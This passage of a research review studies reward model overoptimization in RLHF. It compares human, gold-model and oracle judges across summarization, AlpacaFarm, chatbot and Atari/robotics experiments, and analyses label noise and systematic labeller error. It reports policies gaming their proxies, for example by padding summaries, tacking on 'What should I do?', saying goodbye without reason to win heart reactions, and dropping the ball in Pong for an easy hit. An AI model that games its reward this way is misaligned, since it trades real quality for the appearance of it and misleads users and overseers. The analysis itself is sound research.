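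This decline measures proxy error, r − h. The labellers who rejected the summaries came from the same workforce that had supplied the reward model's training data, so the model had failed to predict its own labellers' preferences. If the labellers had liked the garbled text, the curve would have kept rising. The researchers then sent summaries from these policies back for labelling and trained the final reward models on more than 8,000 comparisons in which both summaries came from one of the two policies at 9.4 and 19 nats.

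A second test used best-of-n sampling with up to 2,048 samples per post, a KL distance of about 6.6 nats. The researchers selected summaries with three reward models and with ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. Human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under any of the reward models. ROUGE had agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from policies trained on human examples, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from a policy trained with human feedback. People judged the results of all four proxies, so the differences between the curves can be attributed to the proxies rather than to a change of judge.

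Few later studies have paid for human judgments on this scale. Duan and colleagues stopped at 405 samples in a 2026 best-of-n test of their reward model and graded the results with a 7-billion-parameter gold model.

### Errors the reward model added

An experiment with edited summaries separates some of the reward model's errors from those of its labellers. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. Other labellers and the reward models then compared each edited version with the original. In the main text, when the improving edit shortened the summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The appendix gives slightly different figures, but also covers edits that made the summary longer.

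| Judge | Favoured the edit when it shortened the summary | Favoured the edit when it lengthened the summary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.2% | 88.6% | 12.4 points |
| 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | 66.0% | 89.2% | 23.2 points |
| 1.3-billion-parameter reward model | 63.6% | 86.8% | 23.2 points |

The larger reward model preferred improved summaries as often as people did when the edits made them longer, but ten points less often when the edits made them shorter. The gap between its two rates was almost twice the human gap. The human gap may reflect a bias towards length, or the longer edits may have been better improvements. The extra 11 points in the model's gap are systematic proxy error, added to whatever bias its labellers had. Policies optimized against such models wrote longer summaries. Adjusting for length reduced how often people preferred these summaries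 to the references by about five points, to about 65% for the largest policy.

The reward models made some errors that had no obvious human counterpart. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters do not ask for advice, adding "What should I do?" to the end of a reference summary raised the smaller model's score 66% of the time. About two thirds of the training posts were about relationships, so the model had probably learned that good summaries often end with a request for advice. The larger model made this mistake only about a quarter of the time, but it did worse on another test. It scored a post's title above the same title written twice in only 58% of cases, compared with 85% for the smaller model.

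Gold models are trained in the same kind of way, so errors like these become part of the standard used to judge proxies. If a gold model favours length more than its labellers did, that excess counts as true quality, and a proxy that reproduced the labellers' preferences perfectly would appear wrong.

### The human curve beside the gold curve

The human-judged curve rises and then falls, as the gold curves of Gao and colleagues do. Stiennon and colleagues reported that labellers judged summaries from best-of-n sampling and PPO to be similar in quality when their average proxy scores were equal, although PPO had moved further in KL distance. Gao and colleagues saw a similar resemblance between the two methods in gold scores.

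A closer comparison is not possible. The human curve is based on a handful of policies, and each human estimate has a wide error bar. The human curve also shows the share of summaries that people preferred to a reference, which cannot pass 100%, while gold scores are measured in standard deviations and have no upper limit. Finally, the KL penalty varied between policies in the human test, whereas nearly all the gold-model runs had none.

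Human data of this size could not even distinguish between the two fitted laws. With the hypothetical constants used earlier, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a best-of-n formula can match the reinforcement learning curve at 3.8 and 19 nats. At 9.4 nats, the two then differ by only 0.05 standard deviations, or roughly one percentage point of preference. The standard error would be about that large even with 2,500 labels per policy.

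The matching shape of the two curves supports the conclusion that an imperfect imitation of a judge can fail under optimization whether the judge is a person or a model. In both experiments the grader had also supplied the labels, so both curves record proxy error. But the imitations may fail for different reasons. Human labellers agreed with one another only 72% of the time on the training data, so their reward model learned from many conflicting choices, while the gold model always labelled the same pair the same way. Optimizing ROUGE, which is not trained on any judge's labels, also produced a peak and a decline. A curve of this shape is therefore little evidence of which errors caused it, and evaluator error can occur without a decline, as the copied summaries of 2019 show.

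### Human-judged results since 2020

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues produced a partial curve by plotting human ratings of InstructGPT policies against the strength of the KL penalty. Ratings were poor with no penalty and with a coefficient of 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. A very strong penalty prevents the policy from learning much, while no penalty lets it drift. The result therefore fits a rise and fall in ratings as the policy moves away from its starting point, though the penalty can also affect training in other ways.

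Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers compare training snapshots of Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter policies. The policies improved considerably, but the human ratings did not match the reward model's predictions. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of human choices between responses from the earliest policies, 70% for best-of-n responses and 67% for responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Bai, Jones and colleagues took this decline as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart.

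Human-judged curves remain rare. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model judge, which two of its authors checked at 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The errors could still be larger late in training, when the policy has had the most time to find them. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a model judge, to grade hundreds of checkpoints.

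*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses a gold model instead of human evaluators on the Reddit summarization data, even though people did the judging in earlier experiments. The paper justifies this by the gold model's 75.2% accuracy on held-out human preferences, but that figure covers only ordinary pairs.

In image generation, *Step Back to Move Forward* (2026) reports a comparison between two policies on 360 samples. People preferred the policy with slightly lower reward scores 68% to 73% of the time, depending on whether they judged aesthetics, image quality or fit to the prompt. The higher-scoring policy had learned to produce exaggerated highlights and excessive contrast, so the result shows people rejecting features that a reward model had scored highly. However, two policies are too few to show how human preference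 changes as reward scores rise, and the preferred policy used the paper's own method.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of Meta's chatbot, provides a closer counterpart to the earlier curves. The researchers trained a reward model to predict when a user would give a response a heart emoji, which happens for about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy with different weights on this reward and fixed weights on helpfulness and safety, and tested each version with live users on at least a million prompts.

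| Weight on heart reactions | Change in users' heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data, because users often react at the end of a pleasant conversation. The most strongly optimized policy learned to end conversations without reason, and it sometimes repeated goodbyes turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. Both optimized policies produced about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

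Users' heart reactions never declined, much as the 2019 labellers never turned against copying. An experimenter who looked only at those reactions would have chosen the policy with the most obvious faults. The fall in helpfulness is weaker evidence that users were mistaken, because helpfulness was scored by a reward model trained on annotators' choices. Han and colleagues also attribute the fall partly to a fixed training budget, which left less optimization for helpfulness. A heart is a quick reaction rather than a considered judgment of quality, and three policies are too few to show whether the reactions would eventually have declined.

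## AlpacaFarm: human, noisy and consistent annotators side by side

The summarization experiments used human judges throughout and the 2022 experiment used a model throughout, but they also differed in task, policy and method. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison in *AlpacaFarm* by running the same experiment with human labels and two kinds of simulated labels, using the same starting policy and instructions. They wanted a cheap simulator for developing training methods before paying for human labels, so they had to check whether simulated labels led to the same conclusions as human ones.

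### The labellers and their judges

The starting policy was LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. It wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and each labeller picked the better one.

The human labellers were crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Dubois and colleagues tested 34 candidates on 25 questions and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. Labelling the 10,000 pairs cost about $3,000.

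The second labeller was a pool of 13 simulated annotators, each a different prompt for one of OpenAI's models. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used an older model, Davinci003. The prompts varied in format and in the examples they contained, and two told GPT-4 to favour long or short answers. The researchers flipped a random 25% of the pool's labels. In practice they replaced half of the labels with coin tosses, which would match the original label half the time, so they only had to pay for the labels they didn't replace.

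The third labeller was a single GPT-4 prompt from the pool. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so the model gave its most likely verdict every time.

For each set of labels, the researchers trained a proxy reward model from the same 7-billion-parameter starting model. They optimized policies against it using PPO, best-of-n sampling up to n = 1,024, and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on the best-of-n winners. A judge then compared each policy's answers with Davinci003's on 805 test instructions, and the policy's win rate was the share of comparisons it won.

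AlpacaFarm used the crowdworkers, GPT-4 and the pool each to judge the policies trained on their own labels. The pool's training labels included random flips, but its evaluations did not, because random flips do not change which of two policies ranks higher. Each judge therefore had the same preferences as the labeller, as in a gold-model experiment, and any decline in the win rate came from proxy error.

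### Which labels led to a decline

With human labels and the pool's noisy labels, win rates rose as the proxy score rose, and then fell. PPO peaked after 40 to 80 of its 390 training steps, and best-of-n sampling peaked at about 16 samples. With GPT-4's labels, the win rate did not fall, and best-of-1,024 sampling looked much better than PPO, whereas people ranked PPO first.

| Training labels | Judge | Variance of the training labels | Overoptimization |
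|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| Pool of 13, with 25% flips | Pool of 13, no flips | 0.43 | Yes |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |

The decline in the human win rate may have been small for best-of-n sampling. The paper reports a human win rate of 51% for best-of-16 in one table and 50.7% for best-of-1,024 in another, so either the curve was nearly flat between those points or one of the labels is wrong.

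Agreement with people does not explain why the simulated labellers produced different curves. A crowdworker agreed with the majority vote of three others 66% of the time. The pool without flips agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, as did the basic GPT-4 prompt, while the best GPT-4 prompt agreed 68% of the time. Flipping a quarter of the pool's labels should lower its agreement to about 57% (0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 35%), yet the noisier labels produced a curve closer to the human one.

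The labellers differed much more in consistency. Dubois and colleagues measured a labeller's variance as the rate at which one of its labels disagreed with the majority of three others for the same pair. The rate was 0.35 for people and 0.10 for GPT-4. For the pool, it was 0.26 without flips and 0.43 with them. The researchers suggested that a proxy can easily imitate a consistent labeller, while variable labels degrade the proxy and so cause stronger overoptimization.

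AlpacaFarm tested this by adding and removing the flips for both simulated labellers and running best-of-n sampling again. Without flips, win rates kept rising for both GPT-4 and the pool, so variety among 13 annotators was not enough to cause a decline. The flips accounted for most of the effect, which was strongest when they were combined with the pool.

This is good evidence that random noise can cause overoptimization, but weaker evidence that noise caused the human curve. Dubois and colleagues tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate they tried that produced overoptimization. Because they tuned the simulator to produce the decline, the decline is not independent confirmation that the simulator behaves as people do.

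The reported variances allow a rough check. Suppose that a single label matches the labeller's usual choice with probability q, and that q is the same for every pair. A majority of three labels then matches the usual choice with probability m = 3q² − 2q³, and a fourth label disagrees with that majority with probability

q(1 − m) + (1 − q)m

For q = 0.80 the formula gives 0.26, the pool's variance without flips. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowers q to 0.65, and the formula then gives 0.43, which is the variance the researchers measured. The human variance of 0.35 corresponds to q = 0.73, which the pool would reach at a flip rate of about 12%. If the disagreement is concentrated in half of the pairs, the flip rate needed to match the human variance is about 15%. Both rates are below 17.5%, a flip rate at which the simulated labels did not yet cause overoptimization.

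Human labels thus seem to have caused a decline at a lower level of variability than was necessary with simulated labels. Perhaps some of the human variability was systematic and the proxy learned it. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the human and simulated curves also had different judges.

### What a random flip does to a preference

Let P be the share of unflipped labels that favour response A over response B, and let ε be the probability of a flip. The share after flipping is

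P′ = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

P′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(P − ½)

At ε = 0.25, the factor 1 − 2ε is one half, so random flipping halves every lead. A 90% preference becomes 70%, a 60% preference becomes 55%, and an even split stays even. The factor is positive at any flip rate below one half, so such flips never reverse a preference.

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. A 60% preference is two standard errors above an even split with about 100 labels, while a 55% preference needs about 400. For close comparisons, each noisy label is therefore worth about a quarter of a clean one, so AlpacaFarm's 10,000 noisy comparisons are worth roughly 2,500 clean ones. That is near the threshold of about 2,000 below which the proxies in the 2022 experiment learned almost nothing.

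Errors that average out over many labels can still do harm, because with limited data they do not average out completely. If the flipped labels happen to favour a certain phrase in the training set, the proxy may learn to reward it. Once training ends, the proxy makes the same mistake every time, and optimization can exploit it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise describes reward models as memorizing erroneous patterns from noisy labels. Flips thus add to proxy error and leave evaluator error at zero. Dubois and colleagues assumed this too when they called the noise unbiased and said the pool had the same underlying preference function with or without it.

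The arithmetic concerns the labels, and a proxy trained on them does not always preserve the order they imply. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) distinguishes loss functions that guarantee the right order under random label flips from those that may not. Reward models are usually trained with the logistic loss, which lacks the symmetry property that provides this guarantee. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that losses with this property are robust to any flip rate below one half.

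Tests on ordinary pairs suggest that the usual training methods still work fairly well with noisy labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on the benchmark RewardBench with 25% of its training labels randomized and 0.757 with 50% randomized, where guessing scores about 0.5. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that training improved policies even when 45% of the labels were wrong. AlpacaFarm's results are compatible with these, because noise that lowers a proxy's accuracy by a few points on ordinary pairs can matter much more when best-of-n sampling searches a thousand answers for the one that the proxy most overrates.

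### Matching rankings and conflicting judgments

The simulator did well at its intended job of choosing between training methods. The researchers ranked the methods twice, once with simulated labels and judges and once with human ones. The Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.98. This figure includes models the researchers had not trained, such as GPT-4 and ChatGPT, for which only the judge changed. Excluding them leaves only six models and a correlation of 0.94, which a single swap of neighbours in the ranking is enough to explain.

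The two rankings disagreed in two places. People gave the starting policy a higher win rate (44.3%) than a version fine-tuned on about five times as many examples (40.7%). The simulated judges ranked them in the opposite order, at 36.7% and 39.2%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so this mismatch could be due to chance.

The other disagreement is harder to attribute to chance. Human annotators slightly preferred the PPO policy to ChatGPT (55.1% to 52.9%), while the simulated annotators strongly preferred ChatGPT (61.4% to 46.8%). Dubois and colleagues doubted that the 7-billion-parameter PPO model was better than ChatGPT. They had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and they thought its shorter answers had lost it votes. If so, the human annotators got the order wrong. But the simulated annotators also favoured answers from their own underlying model,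 and ChatGPT powered four of the 13, so this bias may partly explain why they reached the more plausible order.

The researchers also had to tune training separately for the two kinds of labels. They chose a KL penalty coefficient of 0.02 for PPO with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, and attributed the difference to the scale of the proxies' rewards. Random label flips would plausibly contribute to it, because they narrow the margins by which one response is preferred over another. A proxy trained on those labels learns smaller rewards, so the same penalty has a larger effect relative to them.

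In a further test, crowdworkers judged policies that had learned from simulated labels.

| Policy | Human win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| PPO, trained on human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16, human labels | 51% |
| PPO, trained on GPT-4's labels | 50% |
| Starting policy | 44% |
| PPO, trained on the pool's noisy labels | 43% |

The labeller with the more realistic overoptimization curve thus produced the worse policy. Dubois and colleagues called this a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. They recommended the noisy pool for comparing methods and a consistent labeller for training a model that people will use.

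The simulated judges and the crowdworkers also disagreed about whether PPO had improved the policy. The simulated judges' ratings showed its win rate rising from 36.7% to 46.8%, while the crowdworkers' ratings showed hardly any change. The label flips may well have made the policy worse by adding noise to the training data, but they cannot explain why the two groups rated the same answers so differently. The groups must have valued different things in those answers. Researchers with access only to the simulated judges, as in a gold-model experiment, would have reported a clear improvement.

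### Why the 2022 experiment overoptimized without noise

Gao and colleagues found overoptimization with a gold model that always labelled the same pair the same way, even though AlpacaFarm's results seem to suggest that overoptimization needs noisy labels. Coste and colleagues covered both cases by running the gold-model design with and without flipping 25% of the labels. Their gold model was AlpacaFarm's reward model, trained on the human preferences.

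| Labeller | Flips | Proxy parameters | Largest n | KL distance (nats) | Decline under best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 prompt, AlpacaFarm | None | 7 billion | 1,024 | 5.9 | None |
| Pool of 13, AlpacaFarm | 25% | 7 billion | 1,024 | 5.9 | Yes |
| 7-billion-parameter gold model, 2023 | None | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 12,500 | 8.4 | Hard to observe |
| 7-billion-parameter gold model, 2023 | 25% | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 12,500 | 8.4 | Yes |
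| 6-billion-parameter gold model, 2022 | None | 3 million to 3 billion | 60,000 | 10.0 | Yes |

Coste and colleagues reported that overoptimization was difficult to observe without label noise in the range they could test, and noted that this was consistent with AlpacaFarm's results. But when they trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on the same clean labels with different random seeds, some overoptimized, although the one with the highest loss on held-out comparisons did not.

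One possible explanation is the size of the proxy. Larger proxies overoptimized less in the 2022 experiment, and AlpacaFarm's were more than twice as large as the largest proxy there. Size relative to the labeller cannot be the explanation, because GPT-4 is far more capable than a 7-billion-parameter proxy, and AlpacaFarm's proxies should then have done badly. The difficulty of the labeller's preferences may matter more, and the preferences produced by a single GPT-4 prompt may be easy for a proxy to learn. Proxy size alone does not fully explain the result either, since Coste and colleagues had trouble finding a decline with clean labels even though their proxies were much smaller than their gold model.

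The range of optimization probably matters too. AlpacaFarm stopped at about 6 nats for best-of-n sampling, while the 2022 experiment continued to 10. In the hypothetical best-of-n case used earlier, the gold score has lost only 5% of its peak gain by 5.9 nats, a drop that would hardly show in a win rate. If β were half as large, the peak would lie beyond the range of all three studies.

Reinforcement learning can optimize a policy much further, and Dai and colleagues found overoptimization under ordinary PPO with unflipped gold labels. Like Gao and colleagues in most runs, they used no KL penalty. AlpacaFarm's PPO did use one, which may have kept the GPT-4-trained policy out of the region where the proxy fails.

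AlpacaFarm's use of win rates could also hide a decline. A win rate measures how often a policy beats a reference, whereas the gold-model studies report an average score. If a policy gives terrible answers to a few prompts, its average score can fall a long way while its win rate barely moves.

Coste and colleagues' ensembles, which combine the scores of five proxies, show how differently the two measures can behave. Under best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score over single proxies by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Yet the ensemble that penalized disagreement among its members beat single proxies on almost the same share of prompts in both cases, 57.2% with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy ones.

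GPT-4 may also have failed to detect when the answers became worse. Human ratings of the GPT-4-trained policy at several stages would have tested this, but Dubois and colleagues report them only at step 30. The choice of judge cannot explain the effect of the flips, though, because the pool's win rates declined at a flip rate of 25% and not at 17.5%.

These results suggest that noise makes the decline start earlier but is not needed to cause it. Noisy labels weaken the proxy, so its errors outweigh its useful signal after less optimization. With clean labels, the decline still occurs if researchers use a weak enough proxy or optimize far enough. The cause is then what the proxy failed to learn about unfamiliar answers, as Gao and colleagues supposed. No study has varied noise, proxy size and range together while holding the judge fixed, so how much each contributes remains uncertain.

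### The mistakes that flips leave out

Random flips can imitate the effect of a labeller's inconsistency, but not a mistake that labellers tend to make in one direction, even when both change the same number of labels. Suppose 70 of 100 careful labels favour a short, correct answer over a longer one. After 28 random flips, the short answer still leads by about 59 to 41. If 28 labellers instead switch to the longer answer because it looks more thorough, the longer answer leads by 58 to 42.

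AlpacaFarm contains some tendencies of this kind, which come from the prompted models rather than the flips. People preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. They preferred answers containing lists 69% and 63% of the time, respectively. Optimizing for these preferences lengthened answers from an average of 278 characters under the starting policy to 570 with best-of-16 sampling. Longer answers can be better, so the rates do not measure error. They show that a simulator can share a human tendency without added noise, but this agreement does not establish whether the tendency is justified.

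The method Coste and colleagues used to reduce overoptimization depends on the same distinction. When they flipped labels, averaging five proxies did not prevent the decline under best-of-n sampling, but taking the lowest of the five scores did, as did penalizing disagreement. The proxies had learned from the same labels and differed only in random seed, so much of the damage must have come from errors that varied between proxies. If the labels had consistently favoured length, all five proxies would have learned to favour it, and the lowest score would still have included that error.

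Human inconsistency may be partly systematic. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistency leaned in particular directions in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Those annotators may also have held different values, so the shift may not all be error. The researchers also warn that consistency checks miss people who reliably judge the wrong thing, such as an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Low variance like GPT-4's therefore does not show that an evaluator makes few errors.

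*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the judgments of raters working under the same conditions can shift in the same direction, and that a reward model will learn this shift because it is consistent. The argument is theoretical, but such a shift would be a systematic error.

Newer simulations make the noise more realistic, mostly by letting it depend on how close the two answers are. In *DxHF* (2025), simulated annotators choose the better answer with a probability that grows with the gap between two model-assigned scores. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also makes flips more likely for closely matched comparisons. This resembles human hesitation better than a fixed 25% flip rate does, but the better option still wins more than half the time. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip probability depend on the content of the pair.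 Such a model can represent a systematic mistake if it allows some kinds of labels to flip more than half the time.

Other researchers have asked language models to predict human disagreement directly, with limited success. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models what share of people would choose each label. For preferences between chatbot answers, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement averaged 0.14 when the models answered directly and 0.18 when they reasoned first. The best model reached 0.23.

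Where people disagreed most, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse than ordinary chat models in 82% of the comparisons across 50 settings. In most of the cases the researchers read, these models assumed that all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way. A labeller built on such a model would probably be even more uniform than AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 prompt.

Combining several models adds variation, but it does not necessarily reproduce the variation among humans. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a model judge agreed with its own earlier verdict 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with one another 76% of the time. Dubois and colleagues had also found that the underlying model was the largest source of variability in their pool. Yet in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), five configurations of a model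 judge all preferred stories by reasoning models, in 87% to 99% of decisive comparisons on average, compared with 58% of human votes. That judge had agreed closely with people on an earlier set of stories. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes the general pattern as a compression of human disagreement.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) builds systematic error into its simulated annotators. Each has a personal bias towards certain labels, and in one condition the annotators and the language model tend to choose the same wrong label. Because the simulation contains the correct labels, the researchers can see when agreement between the annotators and the model reflects a shared mistake. They use the simulation to check a statistical test of whether models can replace annotators, and do not optimize a policy against the labels. Experiments that optimize a policy against systematically wrong labels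 mostly use games and simulated robots, where researchers can give an artificial teacher specific faults and still compute the true reward.

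## Games and simulated robots, where the true reward is known

Control tasks separate evaluator error from proxy error more cleanly than language tasks do, because a program computes the true reward. In an Atari game this reward is the score, and for a simulated robot it is a formula based on, for example, its forward speed. The policy outputs joystick moves or joint movements instead of words, and the labeller compares two short clips of its behaviour.

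Researchers can replace the human labeller with an oracle, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. The oracle makes no errors. A gold model also makes none, by definition, but here the true reward comes from the task itself. Researchers can therefore train one policy on human labels and another on oracle labels, and grade both by the true reward, which neither set of labels influenced.

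### The first comparison of people with an oracle

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this comparison on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, usually taking three to five seconds per pair. The researchers trained the proxy and the policy at the same time, collecting new comparisons throughout.

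On the robotics tasks, the researchers compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 oracle labels. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as oracle labels to equally efficient, depending on the task. On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, human labels produced a clearly better policy than oracle labels. The instructions had told contractors to put standing upright first and moving to the right second. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but this bonus helped the policy less. The human labels departed from the true reward but helped the policy earn more of it by rewarding an intermediate step towards the goal, which is called reward shaping.

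On most Atari games, policies trained with 5,500 human labels did as well as, or slightly worse than, policies trained with the same number of oracle labels. They often did about as well as policies trained with 3,300 oracle labels. In the driving game Enduro, a policy exploring at random rarely passes another car, but labellers rewarded any progress towards passing one. The resulting policy beat one trained by a similar method on the actual score.

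Small differences in these results are weak evidence, because each human curve comes from a single run, while the oracle curves average three or five, and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the robotics tasks. Christiano and colleagues also suspected that contractors' irregular working hours had concentrated the labels on a few stages of training, which would lower performance even if every label were correct.

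### Labellers who rewarded apparent progress

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found a case where human shaping hurt performance. They trained policies on nine games with expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons. Human labels and the oracle's labels gave similar results in most games. Human labels did better only in Beamrider, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

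In Pong and Breakout, the labellers prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. The policy sometimes learned to drop the ball because the restart offered an easy hit. Suppose labellers in effect count a hit as +1 and a lost ball as −0.5, while Pong's score gives nothing for a hit and −1 for a lost ball. Dropping the ball and hitting the next one earns +0.5 by the labellers' standard and −1 by the game's.

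In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators penalized deaths, which the score ignores, and the policy became passive. More generally, Ibarz and colleagues found that annotators preferred clips in which the policy seemed to explore in particular directions. These labels created what the researchers called "reward pits", which trapped the policy in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

This error is systematic because it recurs whenever a clip shows the same kind of apparent progress. An oracle cannot make it, because it adds up the true reward in each clip, and a hit that scores no points does not change the total.

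The researchers also tested how much of the shortfall with human labels random mistakes could explain. They estimated that their annotators mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, then added random mistakes to the oracle's labels at various rates. Rates of 5% to 10% had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore explain part of the shortfall in that game, but probably little of it in Pong or Breakout. Flipping labels at random, as AlpacaFarm did for language tasks, would not have reproduced most of what went wrong in those two games.

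Fresh labels do not solve this problem, though they can keep a policy from exploiting a reward model's errors. When Ibarz and colleagues froze a trained reward model and trained a new policy against it, the predicted reward in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye rose sharply while the game score collapsed. They found no such persistent exploitation when labelling continued during training, because annotators could mark down the bad behaviour once it appeared. In Pong and Breakout, however, new human labels arrived about every six hours and did not remove the labellers' own preference for hits. Fresh labels also did not stop the copying in the 2019 summarization study.

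All of this counts as human error only if we accept the game score as the goal. Someone who penalizes deaths in Montezuma's Revenge may want a different style of play. The instructions may also have contributed. Christiano and colleagues' instructions for Breakout, which the later study followed at least in part, listed hitting the ball ahead of breaking the blocks.

### A simulated teacher with chosen faults

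*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built around an oracle, or simulated teacher, to which researchers can add specific human failings. It has two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. R₀ and R₁ are the total true rewards in two clips of H steps each, and r_t is the reward at step t. The perfect teacher prefers the clip with the larger total, and each of the other teachers differs from it in one way.

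| Teacher | Rule | Setting | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Prefers clip 1 with probability σ(β(R₁ − R₀)) | β = 1 | Random, mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | Flips the correct label with probability ε | ε = 0.1 | Random, equally likely on every pair |
| Myopic | Compares sums of γ^(H−t) · r_t instead of R₀ and R₁ | γ = 0.9 | Systematic |
| Skip | Gives no label if both R₀ and R₁ are below δ | δ = 10% of the policy's average reward over H steps | Systematic omission, but no wrong labels |
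| Equal | Declares a tie if R₀ and R₁ differ by less than δ | Same δ | Systematic loss of detail, but no reversed preferences |

The myopic teacher imitates a person who remembers the end of a clip best. With γ = 0.9 and a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight, so a robot that walks well and then stumbles can lose to one that barely moves until the end. Asking the same teacher again gives the same answer, whereas the errors of the stochastic and mistaken teachers average out over repeated questions. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) notes that the stochastic teacher errs on close comparisons, while the mistaken teacher also gets easy ones wrong and so produces labels that no reward function can explain.

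Lee and colleagues tested two training algorithms, PEBBLE and a version of the 2017 method that uses PPO. Both did fairly well with the perfect teacher and with those that skipped questions or declared ties, but often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. On the harder walking task, ties and skipped questions were more useful than perfect labels. Training the proxy to expect some random answers barely helped.

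These conclusions mostly concern random error. The researchers do not discuss the effect of the myopic teacher, the only one of the five that systematically prefers the wrong clip. Even that teacher's preferences depend only on things in the true reward, though it weights them wrongly across the clip, so none of the five would prefer hitting a ball to scoring a point.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the simulated teacher faults from B-Pref to single clips, with mistake rates of 10% and 20% and myopic factors of 0.9 and 0.85.

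*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) instead made the errors depend on what the clips show. Its simulated teachers err on pairs that look alike, differ greatly in the force applied at the joints, or are hard for the current proxy to separate. In the last case the teacher flips every label below a certain margin, so asking again would repeat the mistake. The researchers trained policies for three simulated robots with RIME, an algorithm that tries to detect and correct randomly flipped labels. With 10% of labels wrong, content-dependent errors led to lower rewards than random flips in 83% of comparisons. With 40% wrong, a simulated cheetah earned 309 points under random flips but almost none when errors fell on pairs that were both similar and uncertain. Results varied widely between runs, and some content-dependent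 errors did less damage than random ones.

The same study shows that a high error rate can also be fairly harmless. A small vision-language model mislabelled 46% of pairs in a pole-balancing task. The policy trained on its labels scored −201, where zero is best, compared with −2,237 for a policy trained on labels flipped at random at the same rate. Most of the model's errors were on pairs of nearly identical images, where a wrong label does little to distort the proxy. Li and colleagues used no human labellers and left the question of how often people make such errors to future work.

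### Fifty people per comparison

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, collected far more human judgments per pair than the earlier studies. They trained a simulated walker to stand, walk and run. For each task, 50 people judged every pair of clips, and the majority verdict became the label. Each policy received 1,000 labels over ten rounds, the last at training step 190,000 of 500,000. The table shows each policy's true reward as a fraction of the reward earned by a policy trained directly on the true reward.

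| Task | Human labels, to step 190,000 | Oracle labels, to step 190,000 | Human labels, after step 190,000 | Oracle labels, after step 190,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

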